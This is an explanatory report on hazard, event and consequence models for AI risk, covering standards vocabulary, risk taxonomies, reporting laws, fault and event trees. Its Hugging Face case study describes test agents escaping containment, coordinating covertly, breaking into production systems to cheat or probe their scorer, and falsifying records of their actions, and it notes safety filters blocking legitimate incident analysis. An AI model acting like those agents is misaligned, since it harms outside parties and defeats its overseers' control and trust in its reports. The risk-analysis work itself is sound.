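# Hazard, event and consequence models for AI risk

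## What hazard, event and consequence mean

A hazard–event–consequence model describes a risk as a chain of three parts. The hazard is something that could do harm. The event is the occurrence in which this potential for harm escapes control or someone misuses it. The consequence is the damage that follows. Safety engineers analyse accidents this way, and researchers have begun to apply the method to artificial intelligence.

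A can of petrol in a garage illustrates the three terms. The petrol is a hazard for as long as it is there, even if it never catches fire. The event is the fire that starts when vapour from a loose cap reaches the boiler's flame. The consequences are burns, a gutted garage and perhaps damage to a neighbour's roof. The owner can act on any of the three. A tighter cap makes the fire less likely. A smoke alarm doesn't prevent a fire, but it helps people get out of the house. An owner who switches to a battery mower no longer needs to keep petrol, but loses any other use it had.

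The following invented AI case will be used throughout. A company has trained a general-purpose model, one that can perform many kinds of task, and the model turns out to be good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. That skill is the hazard. The event is an attacker using the model to break into an organisation's computers. The consequence is what the organisation and the people who rely on it lose, such as money, records or weeks of service. The skill is a hazard even if no attacker ever uses it. Defenders need the same skill to find the flaws first, so it is a dual-use capability, one that serves both beneficial and harmful ends.

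A pathway is one ordered chain of steps from a hazard through an event to a consequence. The same hazard usually has several pathways. For example, a thief trying to steal card numbers and a saboteur trying to disable a water pump could use the same model but cause very different consequences. A barrier is a measure that can interrupt a pathway. Preventive barriers act before the event, like the tight cap or a check on who may use the model for security work. Mitigating barriers act after the event, like the smoke alarm or tested backups.

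### Definitions from safety engineering

Much of this vocabulary comes from product safety. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51, is guidance from two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards. It defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Risk is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

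On these definitions, probability applies to the harm, not to the hazard. Petrol is always flammable, but whether it hurts anyone is uncertain. Under ISO/IEC Guide 51, the probability of harm depends on exposure to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and the possibilities of avoiding or limiting the harm. In the AI case, these would be whether the organisation runs software that the attacker can reach, whether the break-in succeeds, and whether someone notices it in time to shut the system down.

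The 2014 edition of the guide also replaced the term "harmful event" with "hazardous event", meaning an event that *can* cause harm. This small change is apt because such an event can occur with little or no loss, as when an intruder gets into a test server with nothing on it.

In this tradition, safety means freedom from risk that is not tolerable. A safe product can still contain hazards, and according to ISO/IEC every product contains some. The guide discourages using "safety" as an adjective and recommends that standards say "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", because readers may take "safety" as a guarantee.

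Guide 51 fits AI less well where attackers are involved. It tells drafters to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from predictable human behaviour. The users considered include children, elderly people and people with disabilities. Attackers differ because they look for ways round the barriers they meet. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term "threat modelling" for pathways that include an adversary who intends harm, and treats it as a branch of risk modelling.

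Probability combined with severity can easily shrink to a single figure, usually the product of the two. A frequent nuisance and a rare catastrophe may then come out equal. In 1981 the risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and B. John Garrick proposed a definition that keeps the parts separate. As Touzet and colleagues summarise it, risk is a triplet: a scenario that describes what can happen, the likelihood that the scenario will materialise, and its potential consequences. Writing *s* for the scenario, *p* for its likelihood and *x* for its consequences, the risk of a system is a list:

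R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

For the invented model, s₁ might be "a criminal with little training enters a clinic's network and locks the patient records", and s₂ might be "a well-funded group enters a power company and waits". Each has its own likelihood and damage, and a barrier that stops the criminal may not stop the group. In a hazard–event–consequence model, every *s* is a pathway, and an analyst needs to be able to say what that pathway is before estimating its likelihood, *p*.

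### Risk that can be positive

ISO's *Risk management* (2018), better known as ISO 31000, gives guidelines for organisations of any kind and defines risk differently, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". That effect can be positive, negative or both, and consequences can also be good or bad. Instead of Guide 51's hazard, ISO 31000 uses the term "risk source" for an element that alone or in combination can give rise to risk. Its events include expected things that don't happen, which is useful for AI because a missed security update can matter as much as an attack. A committee draft of the next edition dates from January 2026, so the wording may change.

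The two definitions lead to much the same analysis of a hazard that nobody wants, such as asbestos dust, but to different analyses of a useful one. Suppose the invented model helps a thousand maintenance teams repair their software and helps one gang break into a hospital. Under ISO 31000, both effects are part of the risk, and a manager can report that the risk is positive on balance. Under Guide 51, only the break-in counts as risk, and someone has to weigh the benefit of the repairs against it in a separate step.

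Each approach has a drawback. Offsetting harms against benefits hides who is harmed and who benefits, and the objectives are those of the organisation doing the analysis, which may well be the one that benefits. Touzet and colleagues set ISO 31000 aside partly because it deals with risk to an organisation, while the risks of advanced AI extend beyond the developer to society. They add that many experts reject the idea of upside risk altogether. But an analysis that records only harms leaves out what is lost when a hazard is removed, such as a capability's defensive uses. It is better to use "risk" only for harm, as Guide 51 does, and to list the benefits separately when making a decision.

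### How AI documents use the words

Writers on AI have not settled on one vocabulary. The glossary in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera et al., 2025) defines a hazard as "any event or activity that has the potential to cause harm", and gives loss of life, injury, social disruption and environmental damage as examples of harm. The glossary in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) also defines a hazard as an event or activity, but lists only loss of life and injury as examples. Both glossaries explain risk much as Guide 51 does, in terms of probability and severity.

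Under that definition, the break-in is the hazard. The model's skill at exploiting software is most naturally classed as a risk factor, the term both reports use for properties or conditions that make harm more likely or, in the 2026 wording, more severe. It is not a hazard because it is neither an event nor an activity. The 2026 glossary gives poor cybersecurity as an example of a risk factor, since it could help malicious actors obtain an AI system.

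Touzet and colleagues follow Guide 51 in distinguishing a hazard, the source of risk, from harm, the realised adverse outcome. They describe model capabilities as "sources of risks, not risks themselves". They object that developers often test what a model can do and present the score as a risk assessment. Such a score is an input to a risk model, and it leaves out how attackers behave, which targets they pick and how the damage would come about. It may also be a poor measure of the capability, because success on a single benchmark can reflect several skills at once.

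It also leaves out what the attacker could have done anyway. Uplift is how much using the AI system increases an actor's chance of success, compared with not using it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes uplift studies as comparing people who have access to a model with people who have some baseline, such as the internet without AI. An expert hacker may get very little uplift from a model that would greatly improve a beginner's chances, even though the model and its benchmark score are the same for both.

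From here on, hazard means a potential source of harm, as in Guide 51, whether or not harm ever follows. A model's dangerous capability is therefore a hazard. An event is something that happens, such as a break-in, and risk is the likelihood of harm combined with its severity. We separate hazards from events because a developer can measure a capability and alter it before release, whereas a break-in depends on what an attacker does. Using one word for both would make it hard to ask which to act on. We go beyond the guide by counting damage to institutions as a consequence. If nobody trusts a land registry's entries after an intrusion, that loss of trust is a consequence even if every file is intact.

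ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, lists incorrect information among its examples of hazards. Johner Institute's *Hazard and hazardous situation* describes the confusion this causes. Information cannot injure anyone directly, and a wrong reading on a display is only one element in a chain of causes that can lead to a hazard. Many companies therefore define the word more narrowly. By the same reasoning, a model that writes attack code injures nobody directly, and the hazard lies closer to the victim in the chain of causes, perhaps in a ventilator that has stopped.

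This correctly describes how people get hurt, but it leaves the capability among the unnamed causes, even though the capability is the link the developer can control most. Guide 51's definition of a hazard as a *potential source* of harm is broad enough to include a source several steps removed from the harm.

Older industries have not agreed on what a hazard is either. *Hazard*, an entry in the lexicon of the International Association of Drilling Contractors (IADC), includes differing offshore definitions. One defines a hazard as an object, physical effect or condition, and another as a "situation or event". Translation can add to the confusion, because the French word *risque* can mean either the hazard or the risk, as IEC (2013) notes in its electrotechnical vocabulary.

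Whether something counts as the event, a cause or a consequence depends on what the analyst puts at the centre of the analysis. IADC's *Hazardous Event* gives a release of gas and a fire as examples, and one of the definitions it collects adds that hazardous events can also be consequences. The fire is a consequence if the analysis centres on the gas release, but the release is a cause if it centres on the fire. The choice matters most in bow-tie diagrams, which put causes to the left of one central event and consequences to the right. In the AI case the break-in is at the centre, but a bank worried about fraudulent transfers might sensibly put the transfer there, which would make the break-in a cause.

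### Exposure and vulnerability

Researchers who study natural disasters divide risk differently, into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. *AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) applies this scheme to AI. Exposure is the people, buildings and other assets that could be harmed, and vulnerability is how susceptible they are. For a volcano, the number of people living on its slopes is part of exposure, and the lack of shelters or an evacuation plan is part of vulnerability. The hazard is primarily the eruption itself, and analysing it often includes estimating its probability. Hazard in this scheme therefore covers both the source and the event, which Guide 51 separates.

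Zanotti and colleagues argue for the scheme on the grounds that systems can be dangerous for different reasons. An AI tool that diagnoses skin cancer may be very accurate, but an error can cause a death, so the hazard stands out. A recommender system, which picks the posts or products that a user of a website sees, does little damage to any one person but reaches nearly everybody. Social robots in the care of older people mostly make harmless mistakes and work in small, controlled settings, so the main concern is the vulnerability of their users. The European Union's AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, which Zanotti and colleagues think is too coarse to guide mitigation. Their three components analyse the same risk further, rather than redefine it, to show where one can intervene, for example by banning asbestos, closing a failing bridge to traffic or installing a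 spam filter.

Exposure and vulnerability don't have one fixed place in the hazard–event–consequence chain. With a volcano they come after the event, since the eruption happens whether or not anyone lives below. But attackers choose their victims, and they are more likely to break into organisations whose systems are easy to reach and full of old flaws, so there exposure and vulnerability raise the likelihood of the event. Other vulnerabilities, such as untested backups, matter only once the intruder is inside, and they raise the severity. The list of elements in Guide 51 partly allows for this by including exposure, and the chance to avoid or limit harm, in the probability of harm. The list has no separate entry for vulnerability, though the guide defines a "vulnerable consumer" elsewhere.

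The same difference affects how well a limited release works. Zanotti and colleagues recommend this for general-purpose systems, whose uses nobody can list in advance. Releasing such a system to a small group of users first is meant to keep exposure low while evidence comes in, though they concede that some risks may appear only at full scale. If the users are the people who might be harmed, as with a recommender system, limiting access reduces exposure. In the cyber case, the users include the possible attackers, and the victims may never have used the model. Limiting access is then a preventive barrier, which makes the event less likely but does not change the victims' exposure.

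Applied to the invented case, the vocabularies line up roughly as follows.

| In the example | ISO/IEC Guide 51 | ISO 31000 | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Zanotti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's skill at exploiting software | hazard | risk source | risk factor | part of the hazard |
| The break-in | hazardous event | event | hazard | hazard |
| Systems within the attacker's reach | exposure | risk source, in combination | risk factor | exposure |
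| Untested backups | less chance to limit harm | risk source, in combination | risk factor | vulnerability |
| The losses | harm | consequence | harm | harm |

Two of these words have other meanings in writing about AI. In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw in a system that a malicious actor could exploit, and the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it that way. The glossary also uses "AI exposure" for the degree to which AI could affect a job.

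The disaster scheme is the better checklist for identifying who could be harmed. The chain of hazard, event and consequence has an advantage for capabilities that people can misuse, because it separates the hazard from the event and so separates decisions about the model from decisions about its users.

### Upstream and downstream

This report uses the words upstream and downstream to express that separation. An upstream measure acts on the hazard itself, by changing whether the capability exists, what form it takes, or whether the developer releases the model. A downstream safeguard acts once the capability exists and is in use, either to prevent the event or to limit its consequences. The battery mower is upstream. The tight cap, which is preventive, and the smoke alarm, which is mitigating, are downstream. Guide 51 has a related notion, inherently safe design, which eliminates hazards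 or reduces risks by changing the product. ISO/IEC ranks it ahead of guards and user instructions because even well-designed guards can fail and people may not follow instructions.

In the AI industry, "upstream" and "downstream" often describe positions in a supply chain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "downstream AI developer" for one who builds on models or systems that others have made. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a heading for "downstream impact assessment", where the word seems to have its causal sense and refer to effects in the world rather than to customers. This report uses only the causal sense from here on.

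A safeguard can be upstream even when the company using it is downstream in the supply chain, and vice versa. Suppose a small firm licenses the invented model to build a customer-service assistant, and retrains its copy until it can no longer exploit software. The firm is downstream in the supply chain, but retraining is an upstream measure. The original developer, at the head of the supply chain, uses a downstream safeguard when it watches its customers' accounts for signs that someone is preparing an attack.

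## Sorting AI risks by hazard, event and consequence

Lists of AI risks often mix different kinds of thing. One list may include "bioweapons knowledge", which is something a model can do, "data leak", which is something that happens, and "job loss", which is something people lose. An analyst should sort such entries by kind before ranking them, because it makes little sense to rank one entry against another that it may lead to.

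Three tests are enough to sort most AI risks. Something is a hazard if it could exist for years without harming anyone, like petrol in a garage. It is an event if someone could put a date on it, like a fire. It is a consequence if it is itself the loss, as a burn is, whatever happens next.

Hazards also begin on a particular day, so a date alone does not make an entry an event. The owner bought the petrol on a Saturday, and a developer might have finished training its model in March, but the event's date is the day the potential for harm escaped control or someone misused it. If an entry gets a "yes" to more than one question, the phrase probably covers several links of the chain. Writing it as a full sentence that states who did what to whom usually separates them.

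Here is how six common entries fare.

| Entry | Could exist for years without harm? | Has a date? | Is itself the loss? | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioweapons knowledge | yes | no | no | hazard |
| Deception | yes, as a tendency | yes, as an act | sometimes | split into hazard and event |
| Data leak | no | yes | partly | event |
| Loss of control | possibly | if sudden | in some senses | depends on the meaning |
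| Job loss | no | for one worker | yes | consequence |
| Race between developers | yes | no | no | risk factor, outside the chain |

Bioweapons knowledge in a model is the easiest case to sort. The knowledge is the hazard, even if nobody asks for it for years, and the event occurs when someone uses it to make or release a pathogen. It is a hazard even if every university library has the same information, though the model then provides little extra help.

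Job loss is a consequence, because the worker loses her income. The event is her employer's decision to give her work to an AI system, rather than her dismissal. Job loss across a whole economy may not trace back to an event on any particular day, and slow harms of this kind fit the chain of hazard, event and consequence badly.

An AI model that has memorised medical records but not yet revealed them is a hazard. A leak of those records is an event. The patients' loss of privacy and any identity theft are consequences, even though the privacy is lost as soon as the records become public. A thief's copy of the records is another hazard, which starts a new pathway from hazard to consequence.

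The other three entries are hard to sort. "Deception" can mean a model's tendency to mislead the people who oversee it, which is a hazard, or a specific false report it gives a tester, which is an event. If someone believes a false statement and loses her savings, that loss is a consequence. The entry should be split into two or three.

"Loss of control" is harder to sort because its meanings differ more. It can refer to an event, such as an agent getting out of its test environment at a known hour. It can also refer to people gradually handing decisions to machines, or to a final state in which they can no longer take those decisions back, which is arguably a loss in itself. Analysts need to write down who lost control of what before they can sort the entry.

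It is better to treat a race between developers as a risk factor than as a hazard, and to note it beside the barriers it weakens, such as testing before release. A race can go on for years without hurting anyone, so it looks like a hazard under the question about years, but it doesn't injure people in the way a pathogen does. Developers in a race are tempted to test less and release sooner, which makes events more likely on many pathways at once.

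### The MIT AI Risk Repository

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), at MIT and elsewhere, faced the same problem on a much larger scale. For *The AI Risk Repository*, they compiled the risks from published classifications of AI risk into one database. The March 2025 version contains 1,612 risks from 65 documents. The project's website, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, now lists more than 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks.

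The team's searches and expert consultations produced 17,288 unique records. Two researchers screened 7,945 of them, using software that learned from their choices and ranked the likely candidates first. They stopped screening when there seemed to be no relevant records left. They read 91 articles in full and kept 43 documents. The team later added 22 documents that experts suggested, bringing the total to 65.

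The team classified the risks using best-fit framework synthesis. They chose an existing classification, tried to fit the risks into it, changed the categories where risks didn't fit, and repeated this until the categories stopped changing. They coded each risk as its original authors had presented it, without guessing at what those authors meant.

The researchers had hoped for one scheme but ended up with two, because the documents sorted risks in different ways. Some used broad causes, such as when or why a danger arises, while others listed specific hazards and harms without exploring their causes. A category like "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake" doesn't map onto one like "Misuse" or "Noisy Training Data". The broad categories were too vague to be useful alone, and the specific risks often didn't fit into them.

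The causal taxonomy, adapted from a 2016 scheme by Roman Yampolskiy, classifies each risk by entity (human or AI), intent (intentional or unintentional) and timing (before or after deployment), with "other" for unclear cases. The domain taxonomy, adapted from a 2022 scheme by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, has 24 subdomains grouped into seven domains, such as misinformation and malicious actors.

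Neither taxonomy separates hazards from events and consequences. The causal taxonomy describes how a risk comes about, and the domain taxonomy groups hazards and harms together by subject. In the invented example, the model's skill at exploiting software belongs under "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", in the system safety domain, while the break-in belongs under cyberattacks, in the malicious actors domain. Someone who filters the database for cyberattacks may therefore miss the capability behind them. Workers' lost income and the race between developers share a domain, even though the first is a consequence and the second is a risk factor.

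This is a reasonable result of coding what the documents contain. Slattery and colleagues found that only eight of the 65 documents explicitly defined risk, and the eight definitions differ. Their database is useful for checking whether a list of risks has left something out. But its percentages are based on how often writers mention a risk, so they don't show how likely it is. Risks from AI systems pursuing their own goals make up 7% of the entries and competitive dynamics 1%, but the difference may only mean that writers divide the first subject more finely.

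### Sorting by cause, outcome or mitigation

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) groups risks by the kind of mitigation they need. Misuse occurs when a user deliberately does harm with the model. Misalignment occurs when the model knowingly does harm that its developer didn't intend, and a mistake occurs when the model does harm without knowing it. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and systems, with no single one at fault.

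The usefulness of a grouping depends on the decision. Suppose the attacker in the invented case breaks into a clinic. If we sort by cause, the break-in counts as human, intentional and post-deployment. This helps a manager decide who should be responsible for the risk and when in the model's life to look for it.

Sorting by consequence puts the break-in with everything else that can stop the clinic from working, including a flood in the server room. The clinic needs this grouping when it decides how much to spend on backups and insurance. A good backup restores the records whether a criminal or a burst pipe destroyed them.

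Sorting by mitigation puts the break-in under misuse, along with helping people who are trying to make bioweapons. The damage is very different, but in both cases the developer can restrict who uses the capability and watch for suspicious requests. One team can build defences against both, so this grouping suits a developer who is dividing up research and engineering work.

If no criminal is involved and the model breaks into the clinic by itself during a test, the clinic loses as much as before and needs the same backups. But the cause is now the AI rather than a human, and checking customers doesn't help because there is no customer. The developer needs stronger isolation for its tests and a model less inclined to break into systems. A developer therefore shouldn't classify risks by outcome alone.

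A weakness of grouping by mitigation is that the groups reflect the defences people currently know. This approach puts everything that no single developer can fix under "structural", where the race between developers fits more easily than in the chain from hazard to consequence. Sorting by hazard, event and consequence helps with a different decision, where along a pathway to act, and an analyst can use it inside any of these groups.

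### Which link triggers a legal duty

Governments also need categories, so that companies know when they have to report something. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, defined "AI incident" and "AI hazard" in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024). An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly leads to harm. Harm to health, property, communities or the environment counts, as do disrupted infrastructure and violated rights. An AI hazard is an event, circumstance or series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction could plausibly lead to an incident.

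The OECD thus separates actual harm from possible harm. An intrusion into an empty test server is an "AI hazard" in the OECD's terms but an event in the terms used here. A dormant capability might also count as an AI hazard, since the OECD's definition includes the broad word "circumstance". These definitions help governments count the same things, but they don't impose a duty to report by themselves.

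California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires the developer of a frontier model to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it (enacted text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

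Four kinds of incident count:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of the model causes death or bodily injury.
- The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

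Only the provision on deception can apply before anyone has suffered harm. It applies to an event, the deceptive act, because of what the act reveals about the hazard. The other three provisions require a consequence. If a thief copied the weights of a dangerous model, the theft provision would not require the developer to report the incident to the state until somebody got hurt.

A catastrophic risk must involve the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded the control of its developer or user, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The invented break-in seems to fall outside this definition, however much harm it causes, because a human attacker directs the model.

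SB 53 also imposes duties that begin at the hazard stage and don't depend on an incident, though developers assess the hazards themselves. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish how they identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes the portal through which the state accepts both these summaries and the incident reports.

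The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also bases incident reporting on the consequence. It defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A breach of these rules can count even if nobody is injured or loses money. Providers of high-risk systems generally have up to 15 days to report, and less in the most serious cases. A separate duty applies at the hazard stage, where a company whose general-purpose model has capabilities above a certain level must notify the European Commission and assess the risks, even if nothing has gone wrong.

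Waiting for harm before reporting an event has a practical advantage, because everyone can recognize a death, while people may argue for months about what counts as deception. But authorities then hear last about the events they could learn from with the least harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, which have faced the same choice, and considers near-miss reporting, mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels.

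### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, AI agents (models that can take actions on a computer) broke into its systems while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that it never intended to release. Agents running on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part.

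The hazard, which existed before July, was the models' ability to find and exploit security flaws, together with a tendency to keep going by forbidden means when a task was too hard. Two other conditions are best classed as risk factors: OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and some of the tasks may have had no solution. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the incident came from that group.

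According to OpenAI's technical report, the event began on July 8, when the agents got around the controls and reached the public internet, and they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and July 13. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages on an unauthorised shared board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

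Either the escape from the test environment or the break-in at Hugging Face could be the central event in the analysis. Hugging Face would naturally choose the break-in. An OpenAI team responsible for containing models might choose the escape and count the break-in among its consequences. The choice also affects how a barrier is classified. An alarm that stopped the agents on July 9 would be mitigating if the escape were the central event, but preventive if the break-in were. The break-in is the better choice here because it is the point at which an outside party lost control of its systems.

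The consequences were limited, as far as the companies have established. OpenAI reports that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines and replace credentials. As of its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of July 16, it had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, but was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customers' or partners' data. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

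Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the work because it contained real attack material. Its staff instead used an openly available model on their own machines. A safeguard meant to prevent break-ins had hindered efforts to limit the damage from one, which matters for later decisions about safeguards.

OpenAI had warnings. In late May one of its internal teams saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI repaired the affected service after an outage on July 4, and testing resumed on July 7. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity again on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and told the public on July 21.

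The other ways of sorting give the same case different labels. In the MIT repository's causal terms, the entity is an AI system and the timing, at least for the internal model, is before deployment, a category that contains only 13% of the coded risks. Intent is harder to code. OpenAI calls the models' actions unintended, but the repository's definition depends on whether an outcome was to be expected from pursuing a goal, and the agents were pursuing one. Under Google DeepMind's grouping, the case is misalignment rather than a mistake, because agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks.

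The agents' purpose is less certain. OpenAI says a primary driver was attempts to cheat by looking up solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the attack was mainly an effort to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The three investigators, from the non-profit METR and Redwood Research, had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and warn that these agents were often unreliable. OpenAI didn't pay the investigators, but it could remove non-public information from their report.

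The break-in appears not to have triggered California's reporting duty. An official of the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on August 10 that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Arnold and Llerena (2026) had reached a similar but more tentative view in July, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They point out that three of the four categories of critical safety incident require actual harm of a kind that didn't occur. The fourth covers deception, and at the time nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Arnold and Llerena also point out that New York's and Illinois's laws define a critical safety incident in the same way.

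The investigators' report of August 26 supplied some of that evidence. Agents had looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions and had succeeded, always on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts examined. This strengthens the argument that the agents used deception, but it is much weaker evidence of a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest element to satisfy. The report also came more than a month after OpenAI had identified the break-in. They argue that reports are supposed to produce this sort of information, so a law shouldn't require a company to have it before a report is due.

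They would have companies report unexpected events, signs of advanced capability in fields such as biology and hacking, and security failures, whether or not harm follows. To limit the extra work this would create for companies and officials, they suggest periodic reports for less urgent cases and a short first notice where a full account would slow the response. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

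A duty that began when a model gained forbidden internet access would have applied in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in. It would still have depended on someone at OpenAI recognising that what the internal team had seen was important.

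## Mapping the pathways from hazard to harm

An analyst draws pathways to work out how a hazard, such as a model's hacking skill, could lead to an event, such as a break-in, and what might stop it. The analyst starts with the event in the middle of the drawing, traces its causes backwards and its outcomes forwards, then joins the two halves and marks the barriers. The example below uses the invented model and an invented hospital.

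### Choosing the event

The best central event is one with several possible causes and several possible outcomes. In the example, it is an attacker taking control of the hospital's records server.

Suppose the analyst chooses an earlier event, the model answering a question about a software flaw. This event is very common and often does good, since the same answer might go to a maintenance team or a criminal. Everything the hospital does to keep intruders out, such as updating its software, comes after the answer, so it counts as mitigation even though nobody has broken in yet. The diagram also leaves out attackers who write their own code, so the analyst can't compare them with attackers who use the model to see how much uplift it gives.

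Choosing an event too late in the sequence causes different problems. If the event is "the hospital is offline", the causes include power cuts, floods and botched updates, and most of them have nothing to do with AI. The analysis also leaves out a thief who copies the patient records without taking the hospital offline. An alarm that catches the intruder on the first night becomes a preventive barrier, which leaves little besides paper charts and diverted ambulances to limit harm after the event. A manager trying to keep the hospital open through any emergency may need exactly this diagram, but the model's developer would learn very little from it.

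### Tracing causes backwards with a fault tree

A fault tree starts from the event and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. At each step, the analyst identifies the conditions that could lead to an outcome and joins them with an AND gate if all of them must hold, or an OR gate if any one is enough.

The first gate for the break-in is an AND gate, because the attacker needs both working attack code and a flaw in the server that the code can reach. The attacker can get the code in three ways, which go under an OR gate. They can write or buy it without the model's help, generate it with a stolen copy of the model, or get it through the developer's service. The last of these requires two failures, joined by another AND gate. The account check has to let the attacker in, and the request filter has to fail to catch the request.

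With a letter for each condition, the tree fits on one line:

- V: the server has a flaw within the attacker's reach
- B: the attacker has code from elsewhere
- W: the attacker has a stolen copy of the model
- C: the account check fails
- F: the request filter fails

Break-in = V AND (B OR W OR (C AND F))

Multiplying out the brackets gives:

Break-in = (V AND B) OR (V AND W) OR (V AND C AND F)

Each bracket on the second line is a minimal cut set, a combination of conditions that is just enough to cause the event. The set {V, W, C} would also cause the break-in, but it isn't minimal, because an attacker with a stolen copy doesn't need an account. Touzet and colleagues suggest prioritizing minimal cut sets when deciding what to quantify and fix, because they are the most direct routes to failure.

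V appears in all three sets, so a hospital that removed every reachable flaw would block every route in the tree. But only the hospital and its suppliers can do that, and new flaws keep turning up. The developer controls nothing in {V, B}, so withdrawing the model would leave that route open. The harm the developer can prevent therefore depends on how many attackers need the model. The set {V, W} is smaller than {V, C, F} but may be less likely, because stealing a copy of the model may be far harder than getting past two checks.

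Some researchers doubt that fault trees suit AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that engineers can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers with known failure rates, but nobody can yet do the same for a modern AI model. An AI system may also fail in new ways that no one has included in the tree. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) suggests that fault trees and event trees may be too simple on their own to give deep insight into catastrophic risks, which involve political and economic forces as well as failing parts.

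The first objection matters less for the tree above, because each of its conditions is a fact about an attacker, a server or a safeguard that somebody can check, and none concerns the inside of the model. The objection about new routes is harder to answer, because a fault tree contains only the routes its builders thought of. They have to add a branch whenever an attacker or an AI agent finds another.

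### Tracing outcomes forwards with an event tree

An event tree starts from the event and traces what could happen next. The analyst lists the safeguards in the order they would come into play, and the tree splits at each one into a branch where the safeguard works and a branch where it fails.

Suppose a criminal has taken over the hospital's server and plans to lock the records and demand a ransom. With three safeguards, there are four possible outcomes. The durations in the table are made up.

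| Do staff notice and disconnect the server that night? | Do the backups work? | Can the wards run on paper? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | not needed | not needed | one morning of cancelled appointments |
| no | yes | for three days | delays and overtime |
| no | no | yes, for weeks | postponed operations and heavy costs |
| no | no | no | patients get late or wrong treatment |

Three yes-or-no questions could produce eight outcomes, but some combinations make no difference. If staff disconnect the server in time, nobody needs the backups.

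The same break-in needs a separate event tree for each aim the attacker might have. For example, backups don't help against a thief who copies the records to publish them. The harm then depends on whether the hospital has encrypted the records.

Event trees can start from other points. Touzet and colleagues give an example that begins when a developer releases an insufficiently safeguarded model that can devise convincing phishing schemes. The tree branches on whether someone adapts the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect the new method, and whether the attack compromises critical infrastructure. The outcomes range from minor disruption to widespread failure of the power grid. This tree might help a developer decide whether to release a model, but it mixes steps before a break-in with steps after it.

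### Joining the halves in a bow-tie

The fault tree and the event tree meet at the break-in. Drawn together, with causes converging from the left and consequences spreading out to the right, they look like a bow tie. The bow-tie method is usually traced to teaching on hazard analysis in Australia in 1979, and Shell had adopted it by the early 1990s.

Many bow-ties leave out the gates to make the drawing easier to read. Each minimal cut set becomes one line on the left, with the safeguards that must fail shown as its barriers. By convention, a line reaches the event only if every barrier on it fails.

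| Side | Route or consequence | Barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Left | criminal uses the developer's service | account check, request filter, software updates at the hospital |
| Left | attacker runs a stolen copy of the model | security around the model, software updates |
| Left | attacker works without the model | software updates |
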